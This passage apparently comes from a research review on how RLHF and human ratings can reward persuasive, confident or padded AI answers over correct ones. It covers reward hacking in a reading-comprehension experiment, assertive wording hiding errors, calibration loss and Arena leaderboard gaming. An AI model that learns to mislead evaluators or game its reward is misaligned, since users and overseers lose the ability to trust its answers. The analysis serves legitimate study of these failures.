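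One possible reason is that, during reinforcement learning, the code cut each story to at most 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 can take in only 4,096 tokens, but not nearly that much. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened version still contained enough to determine the answer. It judged the text insufficient for 88.6% of training examples and 86.4% of validation examples. GPT-4o may have misjudged some examples, but it answered 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions correctly from the full stories, so the estimate is probably not far off.

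If 88% of the questions are unanswerable, a model that answers the other 12% correctly and guesses on the rest gets 56% right, though partial clues in the text or the wording might add a little. The original starting model was already at about 52%, so training could hardly have improved its accuracy, whatever the reward.

The reward models had even less information, because the code gave them the question, the two choices and the model's answer with its argument, but not the story. This is like asking a teacher to mark essays on a novel she hasn't read. She can reward a well-made argument and may notice a contradiction, but she can't tell whether a quotation is real. Chandna and colleagues argue that under these conditions a model is bound to learn to persuade, since neither it nor the reward model can determine the truth.

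They also object that the paper does not disclose the missing story. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues do list the reward model's inputs without the story, but they list the language model's inputs the same way, even though that model saw part of it. A reader could not have learned from the appendix that the two models' inputs differed.

The programming task has a milder version of the problem. The experiment's code cut problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which affected roughly 30–35% of them, and limited programs to the same length. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the output limit may have encouraged dense code, which is harder for people to check, but they did not test this. A control model trained on correctness, presumably under the same limits, misled evaluators far less, which is evidence against the output limit as the main explanation. Chandna and colleagues also said they would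 be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

### The corrected rerun

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training on the reading task with the Arena reward, giving the full story to both the language model and the reward model. This required a model that could take in longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer, whereas in the original experiment it chose first and argued afterwards. They wrote new instructions for the reward model, describing a checker that marks each quotation as genuine or unverified and telling the reward model not to trust unverified ones.

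Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, along with the training reward. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When the model could find the right answer and the reward model could check it against the story, training improved the answers.

Several changes could have produced this improvement, so the researchers ran another version with the new model and instructions but with the old faults restored. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so supplying the full story accounts for most of the improvement. Even in this version, however, accuracy no longer fell as reward rose, which suggests that the original decline depended on the particular model or prompts as well as on the missing text. Chandna and colleagues take this as a sign that the result is fragile.

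The experiment's test for reward hacking is narrow because it requires accuracy to fall. A model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance is also hacking its reward. It may be producing more persuasive guesses, but only human evaluators could establish that.

The rerun had no human evaluators and no reading-specific reward, and the programming task got only some smaller checks. The critics explain that they had a limited academic computing budget and that each run occupied eight high-end graphics processors for about three days. They argue that a model must exploit its reward model before it can mislead people in this way, so a run without such exploitation removes the cause of the danger. This is plausible for the experiment as a whole, but it does not show how convincing the remaining 28% of answers were, since a model can become more accurate and still make its mistakes harder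 to spot.

### The reply on truncation, information and intent

Wen and colleagues defended the design in a written reply, saying that cutting long inputs is common in popular software for reinforcement learning, including the library they used. They added that the largest laboratories may be able to afford training on long texts, but many other companies can't. This shows that truncation may happen in practice, but not that models are typically trained on mostly unanswerable questions. A company that noticed its model always choosing the same letter would presumably look for a fault.

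Wen and colleagues said they withheld the story from the reading-specific reward model on purpose, to represent people who have no time to check a long document. Judges in the earlier debate study also worked without the full story. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. The comparison is therefore weak, but the situation Wen and colleagues describe is real. A rater comparing two summaries of a long contract may well read neither the contract nor the passages the summaries cite.

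The reply describes the study as a "model organism", a system that researchers give a suspected flaw to study its effects. Wen and colleagues say that they designed the flaws in the rewards but never instructed or fine-tuned the model to deceive people, or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. They argue that an exploitable reward does not make the resulting deception intentional, and that intention is a matter of degree.

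That answers a charge that they trained the model to deceive. It fits less well with their paper, where they claim to study a "standard RLHF pipeline" and contrast their work with work that used brittle rewards designed to be exploited. Readers would have assumed the rewards were ordinary. How often developers train a model on questions it can't answer, with a reward that doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, matters more than whether the omission of the story was a bug or a choice.

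### What survives the critique

The evaluators' verdicts are still usable as evidence, because the faults that Chandna and colleagues found affected how the models produced their answers. The evaluators had the full story in front of them and were paid more for judging correctly. Training against a reward model's score, derived from Arena votes, produced wrong answers that these screened evaluators from Upwork approved 70% of the time. Quirks that only raised the score would not have had this effect, so some of what raised the score must also have appealed to the evaluators.

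The reason for that common appeal is less certain. Nobody showed the trained model's answers to Arena voters or to the judges from the debate study, so the experiment did not measure how often training raters and held-out evaluators made the same mistakes. The researchers inferred the training raters' weakness from a reward model's scores on a task that Arena voters had never judged. The reward model may have learned from those voters to favour assured, coherent arguments, or it may have relied on those qualities because it had no story to check the answers against.

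Another possible explanation is that training taught a weak model to write better. The starting model had imitated only 531 examples and often contradicted itself. More coherent writing would make its wrong answers more convincing without any special tendency to mislead. But it should also have made right answers more convincing, and there is little sign that it did. Evaluators' rejections of right answers fell by only about one point with the Arena reward and rose with the reading-specific one.

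The evidence about ordinary RLHF is much weaker. In the reading task, the model could gain almost no reward by trying to be right, so persuasion was the main way left to gain more. In the corrected rerun, it could gain a great deal by being right, and it did. Both situations probably occur in practice, and the original result is more relevant when the model doesn't know the answer and the rater can't check it. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and say that this has happened in deployed systems trained on users' own feedback. They doubt that this experiment shows much about how strong the incentive is when developers train on annotators' ratings.

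The programming result has held up better, since most of the problem descriptions were complete and the control model improved. Its limitation is that the reward was artificial, because developers using RLHF do not usually reward programs for passing two easy tests. However, a rater who runs two easy tests before approving a program may create much the same incentive.

### Accuracy and persuasion together

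The results of both experiments could hold for the same model. Suppose that accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, as in the rerun, while the false approval rate rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original. Out of 100 answers, the number that are wrong falls from 51 to 28, and the number of wrong answers that evaluators approve falls from about 24 to about 20, even though each wrong answer is much more likely to be approved.

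This would count as an improvement by the measure used in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). The paper defines false trust as the share of approved answers that are wrong, whereas the false approval rate is the share of wrong answers that people approve. If evaluators in the example approve 70% of right answers before and after training, false trust falls from 41% to 28%. Users deciding whether to rely on an approved answer need the false trust figure, while developers checking whether human review still catches mistakes need the false approval rate.

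That study also had people judge AI answers for a reward, but it varied the explanations rather than the training. False trust was very high when the explanation gave only the case for the answer, and lowest when it gave both merits and faults. Every output in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues was a one-sided argument. The format may therefore explain some of the false approval, both before and after training, and a model that also had to give the case against its answer might have fooled fewer people.

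*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that approval and misleading language rose together under RLHF. Training increased the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On the paper's Marketplace benchmark, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. These results support the general concern in a different setting, but the frequency of misleading language is not a false approval rate, because a reader may notice a weasel word and reject the claim.

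Nobody seems to have repeated the human study by Wen and colleagues, either with the original training or with the corrected version. The evaluation itself would be fairly cheap. If the rerun's starting and trained models made mistakes independently, both would be wrong on about 14% of questions, so researchers would need about 700 questions to find 100 that both models got wrong. Evaluators would then judge both models' wrong answers to those 100 questions, mixed with an equal number of right answers, for a total of 400 verdicts. At three minutes per verdict and the original rates of pay, this would take 20 hours and cost at most $1,200.

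## Confident wording and missed factual errors

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training changed several features of the arguments at once, so the results can't show how much any one feature misled the evaluators. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied tone directly in an earlier study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, presented at ICLR 2024. They instructed language models to sound confident or unsure, then counted the factual errors that crowdworkers noticed.

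### Which errors lowered the score

Hosking and colleagues began with answers in the models' ordinary tone. Four models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions, and texts by people served as a fifth source. Crowdworkers from Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid research, checked 900 outputs for ten kinds of error:

- harmful content
- poor grammar or spelling
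- opinions or offers of action that are beyond a chatbot
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- misrepresentation of material in the request
- self-contradiction

Other crowdworkers gave the same outputs an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers then used the errors to predict the scores with a Lasso regression, which gives zero weight to predictors that add little. Six kinds of error received weight. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations lowered it much less. The kinds with no weight were also the rarest, so this doesn't mean that people are indifferent to harm or bad grammar.

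The low weight on factual errors is also ambiguous, because an overall score doesn't show whether the rater noticed a false statement. The error marks don't resolve the ambiguity, since they came from other crowdworkers, who could also miss errors.

As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators an answer to a different request. Annotators rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first and then find errors to match it.

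### Changing the tone

In the second experiment, a hidden instruction told the model to reply either "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Another pair of instructions asked for simple or complex language. Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 outputs from five models, and a separate group confirmed that the instructions had changed the style as intended. The three authors carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error to estimate how many errors the outputs actually contained.

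The table gives the share of outputs with a factual error. It leaves out refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5% to 24%. The last column divides the crowdworkers' figure by the authors'. The crowdworkers caught at most this share of the erroneous outputs, even if every error they marked was real.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Authors | Most that crowdworkers could have caught |
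|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

If the researchers' sample was representative, crowdworkers missed at least 91% of the erroneous answers in the assertive condition and at least 43% in the cautious one. Complex language made little difference to how many errors they marked.

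The authors' percentages come from small samples, apparently 14 wrong answers out of 57 in the assertive condition and six out of 48 in the cautious one. Chance could explain that difference. The gap between crowdworkers and authors was 5 points in the cautious condition and 22 in the assertive one, an increase of 17 points with a margin of error of roughly 15. Assertive wording therefore probably hid errors, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims, which may have made their errors easier to find.

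### An error, not a preference

Outputs that people rated as more assertive also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. People may legitimately prefer a firm tone, or good answers may sound firmer because they are good.

The instructions told annotators to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, so someone who enjoyed an assertive answer could still have marked its errors. The crowdworkers' figures alone don't show that they missed errors, since assertive answers might really have contained fewer. This is unlikely, because when the authors labelled the answers themselves, they found at least as many errors in assertive answers as in cautious ones.

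Hosking and colleagues concede that those labels are not strictly unbiased. The researchers knew what they expected to find and could see how assertive each answer was, so they may have searched the assertive ones harder for errors. Labels from independent experts who didn't know the hypothesis would have been a better reference.

Different crowdworkers scored quality and marked errors, but both groups judged assertive answers more favorably. Suppose a developer trained a model on the quality scores and hired the error markers to check the result. If training changed the model's tone from ordinary to assertive, the reported rate of factual errors would fall from 4.3% to 2.2%, while the rate the authors found would rise from 20.3% to 24.6%. Asking evaluators separately about made-up facts, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, does not remove this problem.

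### The same answer with different explanations

Changing an answer's tone can also change its content, as happened with the cautious answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* by keeping a model's answer fixed and varying the explanation. *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the study (UC Irvine, 2025). The 301 participants read a question, an answer and an explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right.

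The researchers measured how well participants told right answers from wrong ones by calculating the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. This quantity, the AUC, is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect separation. With ordinary explanations, participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so the models had information about their likely mistakes that was missing from the explanations.

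The researchers then had the models write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and participants' confidence followed the wording. Longer explanations also raised confidence, but they didn't help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of certainty. The answers themselves didn't change, so the extra confidence had no basis in accuracy.

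Explanations don't always have this effect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that participants were about equally confident in their decisions with either of two kinds of explanation or none. Higher certainty from the AI did raise their confidence. The finding about explanations is compatible with the earlier one, because confidence in one's own decision differs from confidence in a model's answer.

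People may rely on a plainly worded answer about as often as on one that claims certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 25 people saw difficult questions about capital cities and the opening words of an AI's reply, and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on replies that opened with phrases such as "I'm certain it's" nearly 90% of the time, and on those with plain openings such as "The answer is" about as often. When the opening expressed doubt, they looked up the answer about 90% of the time.

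People may not notice faint hedges. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical chatbots, participants rated the advice as confident whether its wording was firm or tentative. One tentative reply began "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration", and a single "probably" may not have been enough to signal doubt.

### When confidence is a good guide

A reader who can't check a claim has good reason to trust a confident source if that source is usually right when it is confident. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, and the confidence of such a model is evidence about whether its answer is correct.

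Experiments support this defence. In another part of *Relying on the Unreliable*, the AI sounded certain only when it was right and doubtful only when it was wrong. Participants, who learned after each round whether they had chosen well, made the right choice 97% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues also selected the judgments in which an explanation's wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, participants told right answers from wrong ones better than they had with ordinary explanations.

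The effect of hedges depends on which turns they are added to, though. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a test in which researchers hedged exactly those turns where the AI was wrong. People's acceptance of these turns fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change for correct turns. When the researchers instead placed hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty, 69% of the hedges fell on wrong turns. Acceptance of those turns fell from 57% to 41%, which could have been chance, while acceptance of the hedged correct turns fell from 87% to 49%.

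The wording of current models' answers often gives no useful signal that an answer may be wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail missing. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40% of the time, so hedging was somewhat informative. But 75% of wrong answers had no hedge, and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.56. The models did little or no reasoning before answering, so the figures may differ in other settings.

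Explicit claims of certainty are also unreliable. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted models to state their certainty. About 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 39% and 49% for two Llama 3.1 models. Participants relied too heavily on strong wording in all five languages tested, which suggests that recruiting evaluators who speak another language would not remove this shared error.

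People can also be slow to adjust. In one version of the capital-city game, the AI gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds and was calibrated for the remaining 30. Participants made the right choice in 86% of those later rounds, although the AI's confidence was then fully reliable. Other participants, who had seen the AI express needless doubt early on, recovered to 98%.

### Whether training makes models more assertive

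Hosking and colleagues also looked for signs that RLHF increases assertiveness. They compared Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, to Command 52B, which Cohere fine-tuned on preference scores without the same kind of reinforcement learning. Llama 2 sounded more assertive than Command at the same quality score.

They call this evidence preliminary. It is weak because the models differ in developer, size and training data, and because both learned from human preferences. Llama 2 was also not assertive by default on every request. When someone asked how to make sloe gin, it warned that this might be illegal in some places and suggested looking for alternatives.

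*Relying on the Unreliable* provides a closer comparison, between versions of GPT-3 at successive stages of training. The versions before RLHF used more hedges than expressions of certainty, and the version after RLHF used more expressions of certainty than hedges. Llama 2 changed in the same direction, but that comparison measured the combined effect of RLHF and the earlier stage of imitating example answers.

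The researchers then examined four public preference datasets. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the data show a small bias against hedging but no preference for certainty. Even that bias may not have been an error, since the hedged answers may have been worse in other ways.

A reward model fitted to such data can generalise the bias. The researchers had one reward model score only the opening words of replies, without the answers. Plain openings averaged 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested more recent reward models and found that all of them scored unhedged wrong answers higher than hedged ones. When the right answer contained a hedge, their accuracy in choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%.

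### How optimisation weakens the cue

Rewarding a model for confident wording can make that wording a poor guide to accuracy, even if it was a good guide before training. Suppose that before training, a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, and hedges on ten of its right answers and 30 of its wrong ones. A reader who trusts only the unhedged answers will accept 60 answers, of which 50, or about 83%, are right.

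Now suppose that raters choose the unhedged version of any answer 53% of the time, whether or not the answer is right. As in the earlier example of agreement, the exact optimum then multiplies the odds of leaving out a hedge by about 11. If training changes only the wording and not the answers, the results are:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right, no hedge | 50 | 59 |
| Right, hedged | 10 | 1 |
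| Wrong, no hedge | 10 | 31 |
| Wrong, hedged | 30 | 9 |

Held-out evaluators who still trust unhedged answers now approve 90 answers instead of 60, although the model is no more accurate. Their false approval rate rises from 25% to nearly 80%. About nine in ten of the few remaining hedges now accompany wrong answers, so a hedge is a better warning than before, but readers can infer much less from the absence of one. Real training stops short of this optimum and may also improve the answers.

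Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached high or low confidence scores to identical answers and found that reward models preferred the high scores, even on answers that raters had rejected. They then trained Llama 3 and Mistral models with RLHF. They conclude that ordinary RLHF makes calibration worse, but Llama 3's calibration error fell in nine of 12 tests.

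The results for Llama 3 were different when some of the training prompts asked the model to state its confidence, which let the reward influence the stated number. Calibration error was higher after RLHF than before it in nine of the 12 tests. On a set of science questions that the model answered directly, accuracy rose from 87% to 90%, but the AUC of its stated confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.50, which is no better than chance at separating correct answers from mistakes. Preference data rarely contain numerical confidence scores, so the reward models' tendency to score high numbers favorably may not have come from the raters.

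Developers can reward calibration instead. With an answer key, they can penalise confident mistakes, though *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that some reward schemes leave models much more overconfident than others. Leng and colleagues' method needs no key. It trains the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. The method reduced calibration error in their tests, but it treats raters' choices as a guide to correctness. If raters chose a wrong answer because it sounded confident, the method would teach the model to state that answer with high confidence.

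## Long and formatted answers in crowd comparisons

An answer can look expert because of its length and layout as well as its tone. In 2023 several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and claimed that these models nearly matched it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the models had gained ChatGPT's knowledge or only its style.

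### Copying ChatGPT's style

The researchers gathered public ChatGPT conversations, including about 50,000 from a sharing site, and trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate them. About 70 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, then compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated about 70% of the imitation answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. That figure includes ties, so even two identical models would score above 50%, but it suggests the workers saw little difference.

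On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge about topics in Wikipedia, the same training made the models worse. The 13-billion-parameter Llama model's score fell from 20 to 15 and the seven-billion-parameter model's from 17 to 10, while ChatGPT scored 31. More imitation data did little or nothing to improve scores on tests of general knowledge and coding either. But training on 6,000 short factual questions and answers generated by ChatGPT raised the larger model's Natural Questions score to 27, so a model could learn a narrow task by imitation when the examples covered it.

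The imitators had learned ChatGPT's style thoroughly. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the untrained Llama model also used a list 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the most heavily trained imitator and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. GPT-4 judged 57% of the untrained model's answers to have an authoritative tone, compared with 98% of the imitator's. When asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, both ChatGPT and the imitator gave an overview, a bulleted list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitator's was completely wrong.

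Gudibande and colleagues conclude that workers without expertise or much time missed such errors. The evidence is indirect, because the outputs the workers rated were not the ones scored on the benchmarks. Many of the 255 prompts may have needed little factual knowledge, and the imitators did become better at following instructions. Some of the drop in Natural Questions scores may also come from a mismatch between conversational training data and a test that calls for answers of a few words. The workers also took some account of substance, since they gave higher ratings to imitators built on larger models, which also did better on the benchmarks.

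The imitation models were not trained directly on human ratings, but they copied the style of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained on such ratings and so shaped to please raters. The Mechanical Turk workers also liked this style, though they had no part in that training.

### From votes to ratings

Visitors to Arena, previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, make the same kind of blind comparison on a much larger scale. By 2026 Arena claimed more than ten million monthly users and 82 million votes.

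To turn votes into a ranking, the site uses the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula reward models use, but gives each language model a single strength, β, instead of scoring each answer. A logistic regression finds the strengths that best predict all the votes. A win over a strong opponent therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one, and two models can be ranked even if no one has compared them directly. The site converts the strengths to a scale like the one used for chess, on which a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

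A high β means only that visitors tend to vote for the model. In August 2024 the organisers tried to separate the part of it that comes from presentation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, first published as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), added four measurements of each pair of answers to the regression: the differences in length and in the number of headers, bold phrases and lists. With these added, the chance that model A beats model B is

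P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

where each z is a style difference and each γ is the weight that the regression gives it. The length difference is relative:

z₁ = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Adding 20 tokens to a 500-token answer gives a z₁ of 0.02, while adding them to a 20-token answer doubles its length and gives a z₁ of 0.33. The weights on length and formatting are the same for every model. If longer answers win more often than the models' strengths alone would predict, the weight on length, γ₁, is positive. The adjusted leaderboard then ranks models by β alone, which amounts to predicting how people would vote if both answers were equally long and equally formatted.

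Length had by far the largest weight. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place and Llama 3.1 405B to third.

### When better answers are also longer

Suppose that the length coefficient γ₁ is 1 and that A usually writes 600 tokens where B writes 300, so the length difference z₁ is 1/3. A wins 62% of their contests, a lead of 0.5 in log-odds. Ignoring the other features, length accounts for 0.33 of that lead. The remaining 0.17 is enough for A to win 54%.

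The adjusted figure is fairer if the extra 300 tokens are padding that impresses visitors. But if they contain the steps of a calculation, and visitors voted for A because they could follow it, the adjustment removes real quality. The votes and lengths could be identical in both cases, so the regression cannot distinguish them. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. They call their analysis observational and propose randomised trials to measure the effect of length itself.

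The adjustment also still treats visitors' votes as the only measure of a good answer. When visitors believe a plausible falsehood and vote for it, the model's β rises, and the adjustment removes that gain only to the extent that false answers are longer or more heavily formatted. It does not correct for votes won by false answers that are short, confident or agreeable.

The organisers later added emoji counts and emotional tone to the method in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues). Arena repeated the warning about unmeasured causes, since cheerful answers might also be better. In 2026, Arena's *FAQ* still describes style control as an extension of the rating formula.

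Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records another extension on 12 May 2026, made after Arena began interrupting some one-to-one chats to ask for a vote between two randomly chosen models. These visitors favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to, so Arena added a term to the regression for each bias. The correction for position is better justified than the one for length, because length isn't assigned at random and longer answers may be better on average. If the site assigns sides at random, left-hand answers are no better on average, so any advantage they have must be bias.

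Arena has also started to rely less on votes. Its leaderboard for agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, opened in June 2026 and uses signs such as whether people download the resulting files, retry or express disapproval. These measures still depend on users, who may download a spreadsheet without noticing a mistake in it.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. In its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his blog, Meta cited an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which put that version in second place.

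The version people could download was different from the one tested on the Arena. Willison (2025) also quotes the Arena's statement of 8 April, which named the tested variant as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental and said that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The organisers published more than 2,000 of the variant's contests, added the downloadable version to the site and changed their rules. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental variant consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers in these contests, with frequent emoticons.

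The downloadable version entered the leaderboard in 32nd place, according to a user's post of 11 April that appears in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta told The Verge it experiments with many versions and that the variant it had submitted to the leaderboard was optimised for chat. The rules had not specifically forbidden customised models, and Meta had labelled the variant as experimental, but it had not said that the variant's score did not apply to the downloadable version.

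Two versions of one developer's model stood some 30 places apart in the ranking. Tuning for human preference strongly affected the votes of people who were seeing the answers for the first time. Whether it made them overlook errors is unknown, because nobody has published reference labels for the two versions' answers to the same prompts. Voters may simply have enjoyed the chattier version more, which would be a preference rather than an error.

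Surge AI, which sells human ratings and so has an interest in discrediting free ones, re-judged 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Its example is a real error, in which visitors preferred an answer with an invented line from *The Wizard of Oz*. The percentage is harder to interpret, because choosing between two answers by coin toss would also produce about 50% disagreement. Either the Arena's visitors vote almost at random by Surge's standards, or the 500 votes included many close or contested pairs.

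### Choosing among private versions

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million Arena contests. They found 27 private Meta variants on the main leaderboard in the weeks before Llama 4 came out, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. A developer could test several variants anonymously, see their scores and publish only the best. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

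Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even when the variants are identical. To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of Aya Vision 32B that had both done well in internal tests. These scored 1097 and 1059.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. The difference does look like chance, as LMArena says, and this was also Singh and colleagues' point, since a developer who may discard the lower-scoring copy benefits from chance. The two sides disagree about how large the benefit is. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for their simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place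 and about 50 from 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that the simulated spread between variants was arbitrary. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks towards zero as new visitors vote.

New votes remove the effect of luck, but not of anything that new visitors like as much as the earlier ones did. Suppose that 27 variants differ in quality, in superficial appeal and in the luck of their votes, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. (For luck, this roughly matches the margins of about 20 points in the Aya tests.) The top-scoring variant will be about 35 points above average, with nearly 12 points from each source. After enough new votes, the contribution from luck disappears and a gain of 23 points remains. Half of that gain comes from superficial appeal, which more votes won't remove.

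LMArena argues that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best version is good. This holds if "better" means winning more votes. If it means more accurate or useful, the argument depends on how closely visitors' votes track those qualities, which testing variants on the same visitors can't establish.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated on 30 April 2026, requires developers who want an early score for an unreleased model to confirm that it is identical to the one they will release. Arena removes the model if it differs. Arena also treats scores from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which limits the effect of luck. Developers may still test several variants. Willison complained in 2025 that the organisers' first reply ignored this incentive to submit many models and publish the winner.

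Developers can also train on what visitors write. Arena shares conversations with the companies whose unreleased models it tests, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena points out that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result does not measure human votes. The result still suggests that a model can learn what suits this crowd's prompts without becoming much better in general. If so, an Arena vote is no longer much of a held-out evaluation.

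### Padding that people notice

Style can affect reward models' scores more than it affects people's judgments, and held-out evaluators can detect this difference. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran something close to the controlled test that Li and colleagues had called for. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of its own answers to exaggerate a single feature, such as length, and then rewrite the result to remove that feature. Comparing the two rewritten versions, instead of a rewrite with an original, cancels some of the side effects of rewriting.

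The researchers made 100 such pairs for each of five features. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Workers from Prolific judged the pairs for four of the features. The researchers judged the pairs for the fifth, vagueness, themselves, because those questions were about research on language processing and required expertise. Four reward models then scored the same pairs.

The table also includes the people whose choices trained the reward models. Their column is based on a sample of 2,500 training pairs and counts only those in which one answer had more of the feature than the other. The answers also differed in many other ways, so the direction matters more than the exact percentage.

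| Feature | Training data: chosen answer had it | Reward models preferred it | Held-out evaluators preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 46% | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists and similar structure | 65.5% | 89.5% | About the same as the reward models |
| Jargon | 54.4% | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | 4% | About 61% | Much less often than the reward models |
| Agreement with the user | 47% | Less often than people | About 50% |

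A language model that padded its answers to score higher with these reward models would probably do worse with the held-out evaluators, who chose the longer version only a third of the time. The same goes for vague answers and needless jargon, where the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's on more than half the pairs. For lists, they differed on only 12.6% of pairs, so a model that learned to turn everything into bullet points would do well with both the reward models and the evaluators.

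Bharadwaj and colleagues trace the reward models' biases to imbalances in the training data. That explanation fits lists, which the chosen answers contained more often, and perhaps jargon, but not length or vagueness. In the sample, the longer answer lost slightly more often than it won, and the vague answer nearly always lost, yet the reward models favoured longer and vaguer answers in the rewritten pairs. For these two biases, the error seems to be in what the reward models learned from the ratings. Stiennon and colleagues found a similar gap in their summaries, where people favoured edits that shortened a text more than the reward model did.

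The evaluators' dislike of extra length seems to conflict with the Arena, where longer answers tend to win. The difference may arise because GPT-4o was instructed to make an answer longer and change nothing else. The added length is then mostly padding, while a longer answer on the Arena often has more content. If so, part of the weight that style control gives to length reflects content that visitors were right to value. The Prolific workers were probably also more careful than the Arena's visitors. They had passed a screening test, spent three to four minutes on a task and had to justify each choice in writing. They also saw pairs that differed mainly in one feature, which made padding easier to spot.

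The researchers tested preferences about style and did not plant factual errors in the answers. An evaluator who rejects a padded answer may still accept a false one of normal length. The vagueness result is weaker than the others because its judges knew what the researchers were looking for.

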